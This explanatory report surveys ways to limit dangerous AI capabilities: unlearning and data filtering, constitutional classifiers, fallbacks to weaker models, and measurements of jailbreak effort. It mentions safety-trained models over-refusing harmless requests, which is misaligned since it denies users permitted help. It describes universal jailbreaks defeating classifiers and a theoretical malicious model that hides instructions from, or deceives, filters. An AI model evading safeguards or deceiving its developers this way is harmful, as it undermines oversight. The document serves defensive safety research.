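Handing a model a fact is the simplest way to make up for its ignorance. A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from harmless material. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this limits any method of removal, however thorough. They use the word "ununlearning" for bringing knowledge into a model through its prompt after the developer has removed it or kept it out. In symbols, the claim is that

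M(x) ≈ M̂(c + x)

where M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning, *x* is a question on the forbidden subject and *c* is some text added to the prompt. With a suitable *c*, the second model answers roughly as the first one did. Better unlearning would not help, because the most it could achieve is a model that never saw the material, and that model can read *c* too.

In their example, a developer makes a model forget tigers completely. A user can restore the concept in one sentence by describing a tiger as a big, striped cat, because the model still knows what "cat", "big" and "striped" mean. The developer could prevent this by removing those concepts as well, but the model would then be unable to reason about zebras, which are also big and striped.

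Shumailov and colleagues make this argument conceptually and report no experiments. The tiger example also makes rebuilding look easy, because the missing piece is a short definition that the user already has. Much scientific knowledge is harder to rebuild. A model can't deduce the result of a measurement that took a laboratory years to make, so the user would have to supply it. The argument is most convincing for conclusions that follow from widely taught principles, because a developer can't remove those principles without harming the model's ordinary educational uses, and a model that reasons better can get further with them.

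Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They doubt that these filters can be complete, because whether text is harmful often depends on its context, and a harmless-looking fact may be the one a user needs.

A model might reconstruct missing knowledge during training, without help from a user. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on data that implied a fact but never stated it. One task replaced the names of five cities with codes such as "City 50337". The 5,045 training examples for each code gave only noisy distances and directions to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers then asked which city a code stood for, what country it was in and what people ate there. GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline without writing out any reasoning, so it had apparently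 inferred during training that City 50337 was Paris.

Models also succeeded at four other tasks. For example, models trained on single coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased, and models trained on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could often produce its definition. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which the researchers compared them.

GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt instead of training it on them, and it essentially failed on three of the five tasks. This qualifies the argument in *UnUnlearning*, because a model may use a definition well when a user states it but still be unable to infer it from clues scattered through the prompt. However, the researchers did not let the model reason in writing, which current models do routinely, and GPT-4 did better in preliminary tests.

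The results were unreliable even with training, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions. The tasks also made rebuilding knowledge easier than it would be after filtering. The model had already learned about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it, using thousands of consistent clues about one unknown. A filtered model would have fewer and messier clues, and might have to reconstruct something it had never learned about. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained could not easily do this, though they do not reason in language as GPT-4 does. Treutlein and colleagues leave open how far the ability extends to more complex knowledge and how much it matters in practice.

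None of these experiments involved a long practical task, in which small weaknesses can add up. Suppose a project has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82% of such projects, compared with 36% at 95% per step and 12% at 90%. If a model is slightly less reliable with information it has just read than with knowledge it learned in training, the difference would barely affect its quiz score but could make a long project fail. The drop is smaller when the model can notice a mistake and try again, which depends heavily on the field. A model can usually find out within seconds that a program doesn't work, but it may take days to learn that a laboratory procedure has failed, with no hint of the cause.

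### Filtering a skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to filter computer security skills out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters that it introduced in October 2026. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with far more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

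*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rise steadily as this training increased. The company traced the rise to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

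Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained on the full data. In each task of its in-house test, the model receives a program's source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to write working code, called an exploit, that takes advantage of a recently disclosed flaw. The table gives the scores from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

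| | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

With the full data, the new training added 57.2 percentage points to K3's score. Removing the security data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model therefore learned most of its additional skill from material that Moonshot kept because it was not about security.

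The score understates the loss a little, because allowing three attempts per task can hide a drop in reliability. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate for a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. The share of tasks the model never solved doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, as Maier points out, 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download.

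The case is also a weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of pretraining. Moonshot filtered only the data used after K3's pretraining. Filtering the pretraining data too might have lowered the score further, but it would have required training a new base model.

### Why a skill is harder to filter out than facts

O'Brien and colleagues kept most of the unwanted biology out of their models by deleting a small share of the training documents. This worked because little else in the data taught it. Exploiting a software flaw also takes some specialist knowledge, but much of the work is reading unfamiliar code, predicting what it will do, writing a program and testing it. Ordinary programming data teaches all of these skills. The model needs them for many other purposes, as it does the concepts "big" and "striped" in *UnUnlearning*.

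Moonshot's test also resembles an open-book exam. The source code and the hint supply many of the facts a task requires, so missing knowledge matters less. A model can also make up for more of it by experimenting, since it can run a program and see at once whether an attempt has worked.

Siddiqui and colleagues explain that filtering works only if a developer can identify almost all the data that gives rise to a capability, and that tracing a capability to particular data remains an unsolved problem. Moonshot could identify the data about security, but some of the data that made its model good at exploiting flaws was probably about something else.

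No published test seems to show whether retraining K3.1 Pro restores what Moonshot removed. The nearest evidence is in *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) by Cognition, which makes AI coding agents. Cognition trained the older Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning on tasks from science, software performance, cybersecurity and other areas. The table compares the resulting model, SWE-2.1, with Moonshot's K3.1 and with SWE-2, its predecessor, which Cognition also built on K3. Both benchmarks test how well a model can exploit software flaws.

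| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 36.1 | 12.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 74.7 | 20.7% |
| SWE-2.1 | 80.0 | 27.3% |

Cognition therefore surpassed the filtered model from the same starting point, K3, about a month after Moonshot introduced the filtered version. The result does not test recovery, because K3 had never been through Moonshot's filtering. Cognition's training also included security tasks, so the scores do not show how much general practice would have achieved alone. They do show a practical limit of filtering one release in a series, because K3's weights were already public and anyone with enough resources could build on those instead.

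SWE-2.1 also solved more of the ExploitGym tasks the longer it worked, over runs of up to six hours. Its performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time. In this field, a model can therefore complete a long task despite making mistakes, because it can detect that an attempt has failed and try another.

Cognition's results are also some evidence that exploitation skill is not just a by-product of good programming. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 25.3 on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, compared with 19.9 for K3.1. Yet Muse Wonder Full, a stronger version of the same model, solved only 2.3% of the ExploitGym tasks. The low score could be due to refusals or to a lack of security training. If it is due to a lack of training, a developer can keep more of this skill out of a good programming model than Moonshot did.

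### The cost to legitimate users

People who defend software need exploits too, because a working one shows a security team that a flaw is real and urgent. Moonshot argues, according to AsiaOne, that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. The model's 9.5-point drop on the exploit test therefore probably hurts these defenders as well. A larger reduction would hinder more attackers and more defenders, and could eventually make the model worse at ordinary programming.

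The trade-off seems better in biology, because most people who need help with biology never need the filtered facts. But O'Brien and colleagues' finding of no apparent net loss covers only knowledge outside biology, and the people most likely to notice a loss work close to the filtered subject. The researchers also used an existing benchmark to define unwanted knowledge, which let them avoid the hardest question of where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable uses. They warn that deleting so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

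They expect better classifiers to reduce this problem. But a classifier can't help when a document is useful to a vaccine researcher and an attacker for the same reason, because the developer has to either keep it or delete it.

Siddiqui and colleagues defend strict limits on what a model can do, regardless of context. They point out that people often get round context-sensitive rules by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. This doesn't work on a model that lacks the capability, but such a model also can't help a researcher with a genuine reason. They conjecture that strict limits, rather than training a model to follow its users' intentions, cause most of the performance loss in safety training. As support, they cite the tendency of safety-trained models to refuse harmless requests.

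Cognition chose to keep SWE-2.1's cybersecurity skills and vary who can use them. The standard model has safeguards against a narrow set of highly harmful activities, and Cognition is introducing SWE-2.1 Cyber, a version with looser safeguards, in its security product for defenders. Defenders lose less than they would if Cognition had trained the skills out, but because they remain in the model, protection against misuse depends on the safeguards.

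## Guarding access instead of removing the capability

A company that hosts a model can leave a dangerous capability in place and control who can use it. Every request passes through the company's servers, so it can check the request, the answer and the model's internal activity. It can also watch for suspicious accounts, and when someone finds a way round a safeguard, it can fix the problem for all users at once. Legitimate users lose much less than they would if the company had trained the capability out.

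Safeguards like these can be useful without stopping every harmful answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a model can help a non-expert build a chemical or biological weapon only if it gives detailed help with nearly every step. Its answers must also be reliably correct, because a non-expert can't check them. The researchers therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, ways of asking that get detailed harmful answers to most questions in a field.

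Suppose a project depends on ten forbidden answers and the safeguards miss 5% of attempts. A single universal jailbreak could provide all ten, because people can try again and a method that works on one question often works on the next. If the attempts were independent and a person had only one try at each question, the chance of getting all ten would be about one in ten trillion.

### Constitutional classifiers

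Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that detect harmful exchanges. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry and restricts advice on acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each category. The developers translate and rephrase the examples, add simulated jailbreaks, and mix in harmless text so that the classifiers don't block too much. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

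The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. After each token, the answer classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. The system could therefore interrupt an answer at any point, whereas refusal training acts mostly on the opening words.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and nobody got more than six answers that were about as detailed as the unguarded model's. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use.

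The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on jailbreaks held out of its training. The system refused over 95% of these attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. Refusals of real customer traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human testing were on the prototype, which needed more computing, so they are weak evidence of how well this version would resist determined attackers.

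Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that people could get past the 2025 design because its two classifiers each read only part of the exchange. They replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This took 50% more computing, so they added a first check that needs little computing and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more accurate classifier. The first check can be oversensitive without inconveniencing many users, because the exchanges it flags are checked again instead of refused.

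In the final version, the first check is a linear probe on the guarded model's own activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and for those exchanges the system combined the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the designs. A serious failure means that a single method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The first row shows a rebuilt version of the 2025 design, so its refusal rate differs from the one given earlier.

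| | Computing cost | Serious failures found | Failures per million attempts | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

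The savings in computing are large, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. At the failure rate of the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four serious failures on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. They had also found none for the third design, but experts outside the reward programme later found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

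Getting past the classifiers can also make the answers worse. Two attacks of the kind that defeated the 2025 design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49.0% in the other. A developer can't rely on losses this large, since the strongest jailbreak that Zhu and colleagues tested got past Anthropic's filters with hardly any loss.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

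When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added a way to handle flagged requests without relying on refusal. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers the flagged requests, and the system notifies the user. At launch, fewer than 5% of sessions involved this fallback.

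When classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, the fallback sends it to Opus 4.8. This limits capability as well as willingness. Rewording a request may get a full answer from a model that refused it, but someone who persuades Opus 4.8 to help after a fallback gets only what Opus 4.8 can do. Requests that the classifiers miss still go to Fable 5.

Fallbacks also make false alarms less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic could therefore set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many jailbreaks get into this margin without reaching the most dangerous behaviour.

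A dispute in June tested this reasoning. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, so the bypass had defeated a safeguard without giving anyone a new capability. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

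The safeguards hindered legitimate users most in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a rewritten constitution had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, by then Opus 5, which Anthropic says is less capable in biology than Fable 5. Professional biologists therefore still couldn't use Fable 5 for research, though Anthropic planned to give vetted researchers access. It already offered some cybersecurity defenders Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

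Fallbacks also make a model harder for outsiders to assess. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic initially used invisible safeguards for requests about developing advanced AI models, arguing that people can probe visible ones. It soon apologised and switched to visible fallbacks, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

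The arrangement also needs a weak enough fallback model. According to Anthropic's help pages, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may themselves fall back to Opus 4.8 on riskier cybersecurity requests. As models improve, a company has to keep an older model running or accept that flagged requests will get more capable answers.

### How much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards by having experts look for universal jailbreaks and recording how long they take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The experts defeated the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. For the later model, they needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new method. They still found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, and the jailbroken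 models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The improvement has been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a model that the institute's team needed about five hours to defeat for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harms. Defeating recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours. Davies attributed the progress to companies' investment in safeguards, since general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness in a large public competition. This is evidence against the hope that models will become hard to misuse simply by becoming more capable.

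The effort needed to jailbreak models has not risen steadily in 2026 tests. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although the institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. In February, the institute also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If automation replaces expert labour, hours of expert time will become a poor measure of protection.

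FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures effort in money instead. The research nonprofit ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated the cost at more than $14,000 for each. The estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were under $300 each. These estimates cover only the attacks FAR.AI tried, and it expects a skilled attacker could do better.

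Differences between companies weaken the case for guarding access, because someone Fable 5 refuses can try a less protected model. Strong safeguards on one model therefore matter most while no poorly guarded model is as capable. They can still give defenders time to use a capability and governments time to prepare before it becomes cheap and widely available. The UK AI Security Institute calls this interval an "adaptation buffer".

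### What a filter weaker than the model can miss

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some models can't be made safe by filtering their prompts. They assume that the filter does much less computing than the model and has no access to its internals. Running a filter as powerful as the model would take a lot of computing, and the developer would then have to make the filter itself trustworthy.

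The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which seals a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computing. The best-known version uses the function

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Here *n* is the product of two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, *r* is a random number, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Without the primes, the only known practical way to compute the answer is to square repeatedly, *t* times, and using more computers in parallel does not help. Anyone who knows the primes can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If *p* is 7, *q* is 11, *r* is 2 and *t* is 10, this shortcut replaces ten squarings by reducing the exponent from 1,024 to 4, which gives 2^4, or 16. With large primes and a very large *t*, someone who knows the primes can still make the puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a long time to open it.

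Ball and colleagues construct a model that solves puzzles hidden in its prompts and follows the instructions inside. A filter with too little computing power to solve the puzzles can't distinguish these prompts from harmless ones, so it must either let both through or block harmless prompts too. The result assumes that harmless prompts vary enough for such a puzzle to be hidden among them.

Two further theorems apply even to filters that do more computing than the model, as long as the filters can't break the encryption. Both require the model to cooperate with the attacker, using a shared secret or a public key. One assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the other assumes that public-key encryption is possible.

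Nobody has proved these cryptographic assumptions, and no published result has refuted them. Proving that one-way functions exist would settle P versus NP, one of the main open problems in computer science. A large quantum computer would break the version of the puzzle based on primes, but cryptographers have since built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, which they hope will resist quantum attacks.

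The theorem's assumptions about the filter fit current systems less well. The external classifier that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a fine-tuned version of Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. But the probe in the same system reads Sonnet's activations, and the theorem covers only filters without that access. If a model had to work out a hidden instruction before following it, the probe might detect signs of this in the activations. The proof also concerns a model built to open puzzles, so it doesn't show how often ordinary models follow instructions that their filters miss. It does give a mathematical reason for the idea behind safety-capability parity, that a safeguard can fail on material that only the stronger model can interpret.

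The theorem leaves more room for filters on outputs. Ball and colleagues accept that such a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge from the answer. A concealed request for weapon instructions is little use unless the model produces instructions, which a filter may recognise. Other harms are difficult to judge, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. For such cases, the paper constructs a malicious model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter does more computing than the model. This result matters more when a model deceives its developers than when a person seeks dangerous instructions from an honest model.

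### Combining controls

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat limiting capability as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment aims to make a model follow people's intentions and values in context, whereas capability limits hold regardless of context. Developers who see these limits as a by-product of alignment may rely on training and neglect other places to impose controls. Siddiqui and colleagues call for controls in all three places in the table, because each kind has weaknesses that another may cover.

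| Where the control applies | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filtering or careful selection of text | Some relevant text gets through, and a model may rebuild missing knowledge |
| Training | Refusal training, unlearning | Further training can reverse it |
| Deployed system | Classifiers, monitoring of reasoning, limits on tools | Anyone who runs the weights can leave it out |

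Controls on the deployed system can sometimes give firm guarantees about its actions. In information-flow control, the software labels each piece of information according to how trusted its source is, and applies that label to anything the model produces from it. The software can then block a bank payment that depends on an untrusted web page, whatever the model outputs. The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct, and tracking the influence of each source can take more computation than generating the answer.

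Siddiqui and colleagues respond to the objection that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove without damaging general reasoning. They accept that perfect removal is difficult but argue, like Deeb and Roger, that making the knowledge harder to recover is still worthwhile. The same argument supports guarding access to a capability, even if experts can eventually get past the guards.

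How much protection the layers add together depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. If two safeguards miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the fraction that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each misses 10%. If they fail independently, ρ is 0 and only 1% of attacks get past both. If ρ is 0.5, the figure is 5.5%, and if they always fail together it is 10%, so the second safeguard adds nothing.

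Cunningham and colleagues tested part of this on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with human attackers. Scores from the probe and the external classifier were less correlated than scores from two external classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier let fewer attacks through than combining the two classifiers. All of them learned from similar data, so the difference probably arises because the probe uses activations and the classifiers use text. The probe and the classifier miss the same attacks less often than two classifiers do, but their failures may still be correlated. The test also used recorded attacks, whereas someone attacking the combined system could search for inputs that both safeguards miss.

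A probe and refusal training may share a weakness because both depend on the guarded model's internal signals. A jailbreak that weakens the signals for harm could defeat both. But if those signals remain and the model answers anyway, as Ifebi and colleagues found with some translated requests, a probe might still catch the request.

A bug in the surrounding software can also defeat a working safeguard. During the 2025 tests of constitutional classifiers, one such bug let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced the result to this bug.

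Controls that depend on different things are less likely to fail together. Monitoring an account over several weeks can reveal a pattern that no single request shows, and Anthropic keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days partly for this reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the aim as making jailbreaks narrow or expensive and shutting down the ones that succeed. But monitoring may act only after someone has received a harmful answer. Someone who gets past every classifier still can't draw on knowledge that data filtering kept the model from learning. If someone supplies the missing facts in the prompt, a classifier may still block the request or the answer.

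### When the weights are public

Guarding access no longer works once a company publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model without the classifiers, the account monitoring or the fallback to a weaker model, and the company can't patch copies that people have downloaded. The only remaining protection is what the developer built into the weights, and Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the most robust form of it.

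If another developer trains a model on Fable 5's answers, the new model may gain some of Fable 5's capabilities without its safeguards, so Anthropic's classifiers also look for attempts to copy it. Other developers may also reach the same capability independently and publish a model that has it. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones, so guarding a new capability on a hosted model may delay its unguarded release by less than a year.
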